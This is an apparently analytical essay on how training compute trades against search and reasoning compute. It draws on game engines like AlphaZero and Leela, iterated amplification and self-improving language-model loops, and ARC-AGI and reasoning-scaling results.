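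On the 9 by 9 board, Jones then varied the search during play from one position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training cut the computation needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to a search of a single position. A program that needs to search 225 positions could therefore play equally well by searching only one after about 100 times as much training.

Training ten times as much to cut search fifteenfold saves compute overall only if the program plays often enough. If training takes T compute and all later play takes P, the total goes from T + P to 10T + P/15, which is lower only when P is more than about 9.6 times T. For one hard problem, searching takes much less compute than training until a single call suffices. Jones was initially surprised that training could replace search so readily, and explained that training takes more compute because it has to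 improve the network across all the positions that might come up, while search has to find a good move in only one.

### How small a step can be

During training, the size of each search affects how much the network can learn from it. A search that is too small mostly reproduces the network's own output, while one that is too large takes so long that too few games get played. Braun raised the number of simulations in stages from 300 to 600 per move as his network improved. Even at 600, the search picked the same best move as a search of 10,000 simulations in only 72.4% of positions.

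AlphaZero's original method may fail to improve its policy when the search runs very few simulations, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. If a position has 30 legal moves and the search runs only four simulations, at least 26 moves get no visits. Training then pushes the probabilities of those moves towards zero, without any evidence that they are bad.

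Their replacement, Gumbel AlphaZero, first draws a few different candidate moves at random, favouring those the network gives a high probability. It then divides the simulations among them, as *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains. With 16 simulations and four candidates, each candidate first gets two. The search drops the two weaker candidates and runs four more simulations on each of the others, and the program plays the winner. Instead of visit counts, the training target uses the values the search found for the moves it examined and the network's own estimate for the rest, so an unexamined move does not count as bad.

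In its simplest form, the new target multiplies each move's old probability by exp(Q/η), where Q is the move's value and η controls the size of the change, then rescales the results to sum to one. If moves A and B again have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and values 0 and 0.2, then with η = 0.1, B's probability rises from 20% to about 65%. This update guarantees a better policy when the values are accurate. To handle inaccurate values, Oren and colleagues discount each move's estimated advantage according to its uncertainty. If the uncertainty halves the difference between A and B, B rises only to about 40%. Their method outperformed the standard one overall on a set of tasks that included chess and 9 by 9 Go.

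Danihelka and colleagues reported that their algorithms matched the best existing results in Go and chess, and did much better than earlier methods when using few simulations. *MiniZero* (2023) trains with as few as two simulations per move, close to the smallest step possible. Because larger searches still help, it proposes saving most of the simulations for the end. Over 300 rounds with an average of 16 simulations per move, the early rounds use two and the last ten use 200.

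Small steps work less well when the training target doesn't account for them. Braun tried a controller that predicted which positions needed little search and gave some of them an eighth of the usual number of simulations. The move probabilities agreed well with those from deep searches, but networks trained on them were 60 to 100 points weaker. Braun suspects that the small searches agreed with the deep ones mainly where the network's predictions were already good, so it learned little from them.

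These results support Christiano's picture of many small steps, but they also show a limit on what the steps can achieve. Braun's run had roughly 817 rounds, each a block of training followed by the release of a new network for self-play. If every round preserved the full gain from its 300 simulations, even a few dozen rounds would equal an impossibly large search. Instead, the network stopped improving much at a strength well short of the best engines. Continuing with a larger network matched that strength but did not clearly exceed it. Braun thought further training might add tens of points, but not hundreds, without another change such as a different network size or amount of search. Past some point, distillation loses about as much in each round as the search gains.

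### A free simulator and a clear winner

Braun estimates that his training run used about 100 billion simulations, and in each one the program could check the rules almost instantly. If each simulation had required a one-minute laboratory test, running the tests one at a time would have taken about 190,000 years. Programs can also work without the rules by learning to predict the results of their moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero, which searches inside such a learned model. But MuZero has to learn the model from real play, which supplies the information that the rules would have provided.

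Practical tasks also often lack a clear winner. An earlier version of Braun's system had trouble when many of its training games ended without one. It cut off very long games at a fixed number of moves and labelled them with the value from a shallow search. It also left many late positions out of training, so the network never learned to finish a winning game. As a result, more games reached the move limit, and their unreliable labels made the network worse at endings. At the worst point, 27 to 32% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of new training positions carried a label from an unfinished game. Play recovered after Braun restored full searches at the end of games and made several other changes at the same time.

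Dionisopoulos and colleagues chose chess to study how language models learn to reason partly because an engine can grade any move with little computation and far better than a person. Known answers in mathematics and tests for code allow similar checking. A request to make money for a user, as in Dai's example, has no list of legal moves and no final score. Someone would have to ask the user which outcomes she would accept, and she could answer only a few of the questions a search would raise.

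## Experiments with repeated rounds of amplification and distillation

Christiano intended amplification for tasks with no final score, where training has to rely on a person who knows how to split a question and combine the answers. In October 2018, he and two colleagues tested whether training can work with only that person's help. Other researchers have since removed the person too, using training loops in which a language model writes its own problems and learns from its own answers.

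### The first test

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a transformer called X, which at first answered at random. An expert, H, could take a question, put a few sub-questions to X and work out an answer from the replies. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question, reply and final answer.
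2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to imitate the way H splits questions and combines replies.
3. H′ answers a much larger number of questions in H's place, again with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from the third process directly, in one call.

The third process is amplification, which makes three to ten calls to X per question, and the fourth is distillation. Both run continuously, so the rounds overlap and X learns from an amplified system that improves as X does. To keep training stable, H′ consults an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one.

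OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) reports experiments on five tasks. H stands for a human, but in these experiments it was a program written for each task. The paper explains that a real person would have introduced complications.

| Task | Facts given | Question | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | a rule that sends each of 64 items to another place | Where does an item end up after *k* applications? | 7,000 |
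| Sequential assignments | a function table and 64 definitions, some of which refer to earlier ones | What is the value of one variable? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | a number for each six-digit binary string | What is the sum over all strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, with one labelled point in each | What is the label in this point's tree? | 20,000 |
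| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How many links lead from one point to another? | 24,000 |

Permutation powering shows how the rounds build on one another. Suppose there are eight items, and the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 to 3. To find where item 1 is after five applications, H halves the number and asks X where item 1 is after two applications (7), and then where item 7 is after two more (8). For the remaining application, H looks up where the rule sends 8, which gives the answer, 3.

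At the start X's answers are useless, but H can answer questions about two or three applications using look-ups alone, and X learns these first. H can then use X to answer questions about four to seven applications. Once X has learned those, H can use it for eight to 15, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. Answering a question about 63 applications with only H and look-ups would take 31 uses of H and 63 look-ups. Once X has learned to handle up to 31 applications, the same question takes one use of H, two calls to X and one look-up.

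At every level, the amplified system was more accurate than X, which was learning to copy it. The amplified system's accuracy at each new level was slightly below X's at the level before, because H needs several correct replies at once. Christiano and colleagues gradually increased the problem size from eight items to 64, moving on whenever X reproduced at least 85% of its training answers. This test compares X with the amplified system, so it does not require knowing the true answers.

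Shortest path needs a different method, since H can't halve a route without knowing its midpoint. H asks X for the first point on the route, then gets a second suggestion by either asking X again or picking a random neighbour. If both are neighbours of the starting point, H asks X which is closer to the destination and keeps that one. Early on, X's distance estimates are useful only when the destination is one link away, which H can check for itself. Correct answers can then spread from these cases to more distant destinations.

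X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the true answers, using somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. But X needed at most 24,000 calls to H, at least 400 times fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers the other network learned from. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, because imitating a person who splits questions might itself require a good language model.

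H looked up the facts of a problem one at a time, such as where the rule sends item 8, and got the correct answers from the data instead of from X. These facts were part of the task, so looking them up did not bring in outside information. But the method could not have worked without these look-ups, because nothing else connected X's answers to the truth, and X would have learned to imitate its own noise.

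The programmers also supplied the equally important knowledge that halving works. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks. The result shows that a network can progress in small increments from single facts to answers that take dozens of steps, provided that the method of splitting is right at every level.

### One more digit each round

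*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer on progressively longer problems without splitting them into parts. This relies on the fact that a network trained on problems up to a certain length can often solve slightly longer ones. The transformer, which has 14 million parameters, first learns from correct answers to short problems. It then answers 50,000 problems that are one step longer, trains on its own answers, and moves on to the next length.

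| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | near-perfect at 100 digits | not needed |
| Copying a string | 10 digits | perfect beyond 120 digits | not needed |
| Addition, ordinary order | 10 digits | collapses within ten rounds | over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% at 6 by 6 digits | near-perfect at 9 by 9 digits |
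| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | collapses | works up to 30 moves |

Writing a sum backwards makes it easier, because each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry, whereas in the usual order the first digit of the answer can depend on all the others. On the harder tasks, wrong answers entered the training data and made the next round's answers worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche.

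They stopped it with two filters that don't require knowing the correct answers. The network tended to drop digits or skip steps, which often made wrong answers too short, so the first filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. For the second, they trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. Voting helps because the five networks make different mistakes. On multiplication of five-digit by six-digit numbers, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. In the mazes, a vote among three networks worked about as well as a program that checked whether each move was legal.

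Some errors remained in the training data, and the networks memorised them. After more rounds, the networks were even less accurate on the examples they had originally got wrong. They still progressed to longer problems, apparently treating the bad examples as exceptions. To test how much error the process could tolerate, Lee and colleagues deliberately added mistakes after round 5 or round 20. In both cases accuracy crashed once there were too many mistakes, but the network tolerated more after 20 rounds. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits, did more damage than random numbers.

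Small increments worked better at first. A network that could multiply five-digit numbers did poorly when it went straight to six-digit ones. It succeeded when one number grew by a digit and the other then caught up one digit per round. At that pace, reaching 10 by 10 digits takes 41 rounds. In later rounds, the networks could solve problems further beyond their training data, so the increments could grow, and a faster schedule took only 19 rounds. Lee and colleagues chose the faster schedule by measuring accuracy against the true answers, which isn't possible for unsolved problems.

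The networks received no new facts after the first stage and didn't need any, because the rule for adding 100-digit numbers is the same as for 16-digit ones. For multiplication, the network also had to write out its intermediate steps. Without them, it could not multiply numbers longer than those it had trained on, so repeated rounds could not help.

### Problems that a model sets itself

Lee and colleagues could always tell which problems were slightly harder because they were longer, but most reasoning problems have no such scale of difficulty. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent its own programming exercises, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input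 that makes the program give a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

The interpreter also checks the answers. The model earns one reward for solving an exercise and another for inventing a good one. The reward for inventing an exercise is the share of attempts that fail, so an exercise that the model solves one time in four earns 0.75. An exercise that it always or never solves earns nothing.

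Larger models gained more. The scores of three models already trained on code, averaged over programming and mathematics tests, rose as follows.

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

On exercises similar to those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the other two continued to improve. The 7-billion-parameter model ended 1.8 points above the best model of its size trained on problem sets curated by people. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained less from its own exercises (3.2 points) than from a curated set (4.5 points).

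The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although this training used only programs. The interpreter contains no algebra problems, so the model must have already learned most of what it needed for those tests from its earlier training on human text. "Zero data" in this research means no new problems or answers written by people. The interpreter has much the same role as the rules of chess. It adds no facts about the world beyond the definition of Python, but it is always right about what a program does, whereas the model sometimes makes mistakes.

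*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the interpreter. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger earns the highest reward when half of the ten answers match the most common one. The Solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven answers match the most common one. The *R-Zero* project page lists average mathematics scores after each round.

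| Stage | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| After training on an untrained Challenger's questions | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| After round 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| After round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| After round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's total gain and 76% of the larger one's. Huang and colleagues found that performance eventually fell with further rounds at every model size they tested, though larger models peaked later. The model with 0.6 billion parameters performed best after one round, and the one with 4 billion after three.

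One cause was that some of the answers used as labels were wrong. According to VentureBeat, 79% were correct in the first round, and the share fell as the questions got harder. This is hard to avoid because the Challenger's reward favours the questions on which a vote is least reliable. Lee and colleagues instead kept only answers on which nearly all their networks agreed. They could do this because making the problems longer kept them hard enough to learn from. The Solver, however, would learn almost nothing if it trained only on questions where all ten answers agreed.

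### What keeps the rounds going

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such loops stall. A model that learns from its own answers reinforces its mistaken beliefs, and because its knowledge is fixed, its questions grow more alike. The paper's method, R-Few, shows the Challenger up to five human-written examples as it writes questions, and mixes some of these examples into the Solver's training. The examples come from a collection of about 232,000 questions taken from the web. The scores below are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, a different set from the one above.

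| Training | Questions from people | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, the whole collection | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few differs from R-Zero in both its data and how it chooses the Solver's training questions, so the examples can't account for the whole gap between them. The two versions of R-Few are a cleaner comparison, and the extra 9,300 or so examples added 0.8 points to the smaller model and 1.6 to the larger. Even a little outside data helped. With 5% of the collection, the 8-billion-parameter model slightly passed the model trained on all of it, while the 4-billion-parameter model remained 3.6 points behind.

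Questions can become alike even when the check on answers is reliable. In a Stanford student project, the *CS224R Final Report*, one model invented puzzles in which a solver has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers, and a program checked every answer exactly. The inventing model soon settled on a single, hard difficulty level, and the solver got steadily worse. It ended at 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for a solver trained on ordinary puzzles.

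For tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing, there is no interpreter and a vote makes little sense. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third network, the Judge, which scores the Solver's answers and learns along with the other two. To avoid training the Judge on its own scores, the method uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other kind, which uses amplification, the Challenger splits a question into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer should be better than the one the Solver gives in a single call.

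Chu and colleagues asked a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the combined answers with the Solver's direct answers. The combined answer won only 21.1% of the time in the first round, more than half the time from the fourth round on, and later about 70 to 80% of the time. Splitting questions therefore made the Solver's answers worse at first and better once the Solver was stronger. Chu and colleagues attribute this change to the Solver becoming more reliable on the parts. The questions also got harder from round to round, which may have given splitting more of an advantage. Either way, a single small amplification does not always improve the answers, so Christiano's requirement that amplification gain more than distillation loses can fail at the amplification step.

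In tests by Chu and colleagues, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar method peaked at round two. With a Judge that did not learn, J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds. With J-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. Its average on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8.

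J-Zero still relied on outside information. Its Judge started as an existing answer-scoring model, and such models learn from large sets of preferences collected with people's help. Chu and colleagues also used the test scores to decide when to stop each method. They did not try starting the Judge from the same model as the Solver, which would be a stricter test of whether the loop can continue on its own.

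Some researchers bring in outside feedback deliberately. *Agent0*, another successor, lets its models use tools, on the grounds that earlier loops could not get past the model's own abilities. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) leave the core unchanged and train a smaller model to write instructions for it. The core's score rose from 52.5% to 90.1% on a test set of fewer than 50 puzzles about who is lying. The core already had the ability to solve most of them, but finding the right instructions took repeated scoring against known answers.

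The number of useful rounds seems to depend on what corrects the system. Lee's networks continued for more than 80 rounds on addition, where one rule covers every length. In the 2018 experiments, H's rule was correct at every level and its look-ups were always right. Language models that wrote their own questions and voted on the answers gained four to five points in the first round and less than one in each of the next two, and then their scores fell. None of the models that set their own problems had more than 14 billion parameters. If the pattern in R-Zero holds, larger models would get further before they stall, but these experiments can't show how much further.

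## Language models given more or less time to think

The language models in those loops changed from round to round. A researcher can also keep a trained model fixed and vary only how much it computes on each task, as Braun did when he gave one chess network between one and 100,000 calls per move. Here, one pass through the network is one core call. If the model has no web access or tools, everything it uses comes from the task or its training, so any gain in its score comes from the extra computation.

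### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can test what a model can do in one pass by asking for the answer with no explanation before it. If the answer is a single token, such as a short number, the model has one pass in which to work it out. Switching off a model's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before replying, is not enough, because the model may still reason in its reply. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an example. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, wrote about twice as much as the earlier model that Ord takes to be its base. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI had used the gap in scores between those two models to estimate what training alone had added, and they acknowledged that the longer replies made the estimate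 uncertain.

A model can also answer correctly in one pass from memory, if the problem was in its training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tries to separate memory from internal reasoning. It finds that models which normally write out their reasoning also do some of it internally, in much the same way whatever the language of the question. Memory explains some of the correct answers. Even after accounting for memory, there is clear evidence of internal reasoning in languages with plenty of training text. This evidence is stronger in larger models and weaker on harder problems. Leela's chess network showed the same decline when it had to find longer checkmates in one call.

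Single-pass ability also appears to be increasing exponentially, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), so tasks that once required a long chain of thought may come to need far fewer tokens. The remark is brief and gives no growth rate, so it is little help in estimating how soon that would happen. Epoch AI does not think reinforcement learning is driving the trend, and says the trend may depend on larger models, which use more compute per pass. A model that uses ten times as much compute per pass still uses far less in total if it answers in one pass where a smaller model needs 200, but it uses more if the smaller model needs only five.

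Some tasks cannot be done in one pass. A 10,000-token program takes at least 10,000 passes to write, even if the model makes no false starts, whereas a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take one.

Researchers have also trained models to reason in steps without writing them out. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) compares several such methods. One replaces the written steps with internal states a few at a time during training, and another trains a model to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in words. These models may still need a pass for each internal step, so an answer without visible reasoning may have taken more than one core call.

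### More effort on the same puzzle

The ARC-AGI puzzles are well suited to testing extra computation because each one contains nearly everything a solver needs. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition built around the puzzles, the organisers tested the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public without any training. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it, so the puzzles require no specialist knowledge.

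Many models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before they answer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one such model, Claude Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-2.

| Effort | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost of each extra point, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.22% | $1.68 | |
| Medium | 71.67% | $2.39 | $0.08 |
| High | 72.08% | $2.74 | $0.85 |

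An extra point cost about 11 times as much between medium and high effort as between low and medium. If the test has 120 puzzles, as the public version does, one puzzle is worth 0.8 points, so the 0.4-point gain from medium to high could easily be chance. The maximum setting has no score because its requests timed out.

Its successor, Claude Opus 5, gained slightly more from extra effort at the highest settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5% at both settings. Two people who tried another set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, so the model probably had little room to improve. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a single model's scores typically level off in this way as it reasons for longer.

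More reasoning can also lower a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows that the model did better on the benchmark's interactive puzzles with its reasoning effort set to none than with it set to low.

Before the curve levels off, there is often a long stretch in which every tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of this kind for AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), worked out that the score rose from about 20% to about 80% over a hundredfold increase in reasoning. If the model needed 1,000 tokens per problem to reach 20%, it would need about 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 80%. Ord found similar rises for several other models and benchmarks,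 though some level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

### Many attempts and one answer

A model can also use extra computation to try the same problem repeatedly. Researchers measure the result with pass@*k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* answers is right. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* draws 128 answers per question and reports pass@*k* for *k* up to 128. It notes that pass@*k* measures only whether a right answer is among the candidates. To benefit, a system also has to pick that answer.

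The difference can be very large. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer.

| Attempts | At least one answer is right | The majority answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 15% |

When one wrong answer is more common than the right one, a vote over many attempts makes the result worse. A checker works better: if it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, 93% of the answers it accepts for this question are right. But if the model gets a harder question right only once in 1,000 attempts, the same checker accepts about 50 wrong answers for every right one, and picking at random from the accepted answers succeeds about 2% of the time. When right answers are this rare, the quality of the check matters more than the number of attempts.

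Repeated attempts can also produce the straight line on OpenAI's chart. For example, a benchmark might have 100 problems in five groups of 20. The model always solves the problems in the first group. Its chance of solving a problem in a single attempt is one in 10 in the second group, one in 100 in the third, one in 1,000 in the fourth and one in 10,000 in the fifth. If a perfect checker picks out any right answer, the expected scores are as follows.

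| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 100 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 75 |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points, although the model never reasons better. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, makes the same point about o1. Brute-force repetition gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis, and the middle of the curve looks straight, so a chart like OpenAI's can't show whether a long chain of thought beats many short attempts. Ord guessed that o1's long chains of thought did beat them, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why o1 took so long to develop. The theorems on chains of thought also suggest that long chains should do better on problems whose steps depend on one another.

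Instead of only repeating attempts, a system can use what went wrong in one to improve the next. In December 2025, the best result of this kind on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%, at $30 per puzzle, from a program by the company Poetiq that called Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly to refine its answers. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model used on its own, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to a copy of ARC Prize's analysis on Longterm Wiki. The two results come from different models, so the 16-point gap and the difference in cost don't measure what the refinement added.

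### Training on reasoning that worked

Reinforcement learning can make some of this computation unnecessary the next time. The model writes several chains of thought for a problem with a known answer, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the steps in the successful chains more likely and those in the failed chains less likely. The repeated attempts and the check serve as amplification, and the training serves as distillation. The model then needs fewer attempts to get a right answer, as it does after training on answers it selected itself, but here the selection is based on known answers. The next round of training starts from this better core and can use problems that the old core almost never solved.

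The core learns almost nothing from a problem far beyond its ability. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one in 8,000 batches of 128 attempts contains a success, and from the others it learns only what doesn't work. Checking the attempts also requires outside information, because somebody had to supply the answer or write the program that tests for it.

The check also gives the model little to learn from. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, even if the chain of thought is 10,000 tokens long. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, every token provides some information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training does from the same compute.

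This may help to explain why reinforcement learning needs so much compute. A second chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement showed the AIME score rising with the amount of reinforcement learning. Ord reads it as showing that a hundredfold increase raised the score from about 33% to 66%, half the rise that a hundredfold increase in reasoning produced. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much training. A chart from the launch of o3, the next model, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens.

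One explanation raised in discussion of the essay is that the chains of thought get longer as training proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart.

Companies could accept this exchange rate while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their training costs. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025 and that other developers were probably not far behind.

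Ord also estimated that a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that 100 times as much pre-training is worth about 1,000 times as much reasoning, which he attributes to Jones and to Epoch AI. But in Jones's result for Hex, ten times the training replaced 15 times the search, so 100 times the training would replace about 225 times the search. By Ord's rule, the gain would then take about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That is a twentieth of his estimate, but still out of reach for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

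Epoch AI considers the evidence for these figures weak because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In a comparison of two reinforcement learning methods at a much smaller scale, one improved more than twice as much as the other for the same increase in compute. Epoch AI expects that better methods and more varied training problems have improved the exchange rate since o1 and o3.

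Developers can also use successful reasoning to train other models. A smaller model can learn to imitate a leading model's good chains of thought, and developers can train models to reach the same answers in fewer words, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI gives an example of the combined effect on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about the same score with 5 million. The number of core calls fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the cost fell by a factor of only about three because the newer model costs more per token.

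### Better cores or more computation per task

Whether recent progress came from better cores or from longer reasoning depends on how one divides the credit. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through the points, and read off the score at the length of the base model's answers. The difference between that score and the base model's score is what training added at a fixed length, and the rest of the gain came from longer reasoning.

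| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers. Longer reasoning helped least on the science questions, possibly because they depend more on facts, which a model can't produce by reasoning if it never learned them.

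Ord concludes that most of the gain came from the extra tokens. But the base model could not use 30 times as many tokens productively. Training gave the new model this ability, and without it the 28 points on the MATH problems would not have been available however long the model reasoned. One commenter asked Ord to suppose that Grok 4 had 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as its earliest version. By Ord's exchange rate, the earliest version should match it by reasoning for 100 times as long, which seems doubtful. In the terms of the 2018 exchange, training produced a core that can make good use of many more calls, and the gain came from both the core and the calls.

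Comparing successive models at similar cost avoids part of this difficulty. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and in 2026 Opus 4.8 at low effort solved 62.2% at $1.68. Opus 4.8 also beat Poetiq's refinement program, which had cost about 18 times as much per puzzle. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with 27 billion parameters, reached 42.4% in August 2026 according to ARC Prize, above the best commercial model of eight months earlier. Companies set their own prices, so the amount of computation per dollar differs between models, and newer models may have trained on more puzzles of this kind. Even so, longer reasoning does not easily explain gains this large at a lower price.

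Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, since these small models tend to be more brittle on other tasks. It also warns that a model below some size may be too small for general work however well it is trained. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that prices for a given score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more costly models. These two findings are compatible because the first model to reach a new level can be expensive even while every earlier level gets cheaper.

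Longer tasks also cost more because a task that takes a person longer naturally takes a model more tokens, according to Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Ord. He therefore proposes measuring the model's cost as a share of what a person would cost. If a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $1 and a ten-hour task for $10, the model's cost rises tenfold but stays at 1% of the person's. Progress of this kind can continue without making the model uneconomic.

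The comparison changes when a model needs disproportionately more compute for longer tasks. Greenblatt suggests that where results are easy to check, a model might need eight times as much compute for each doubling of the task length it can handle. Going from one hour to 16 hours would then take 4,096 times as much compute, while the person's cost would rise only 16-fold. A model that started at 1% of the person's cost would end at 256%. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated his argument with invented data, which can suggest what to measure but are not evidence of what happened.

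One reader proposed testing it by checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Ord has since taken up the closely related question of whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

Toby Ord predicted an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, but not in 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026). He expected that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost might keep rising because developers spend more on each task. He also noted that reinforcement learning works only for abilities that a program can check. ARC-AGI puzzles and contest mathematics both have exact answers, so most of the evidence for better cores comes from the kind of task where this training works best.

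## Language models with and without outside information

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle contains nearly all the information needed to solve it, so more thinking can raise the score substantially. Other questions depend on a fact the model may never have learned. A researcher can measure how much such facts help by keeping the model fixed and changing only the information it can access.

### What thinking can settle

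William the Conqueror died on 9 September 1087. A model that never learned the date can't derive it, but it may be able to work out the year. If it has learned that William took the English crown on Christmas Day 1066 and reigned for a little under 21 years, it can conclude that he died in 1087. Those two facts don't determine the day, so a guess is right about once in 365 tries, however long the model reasons.

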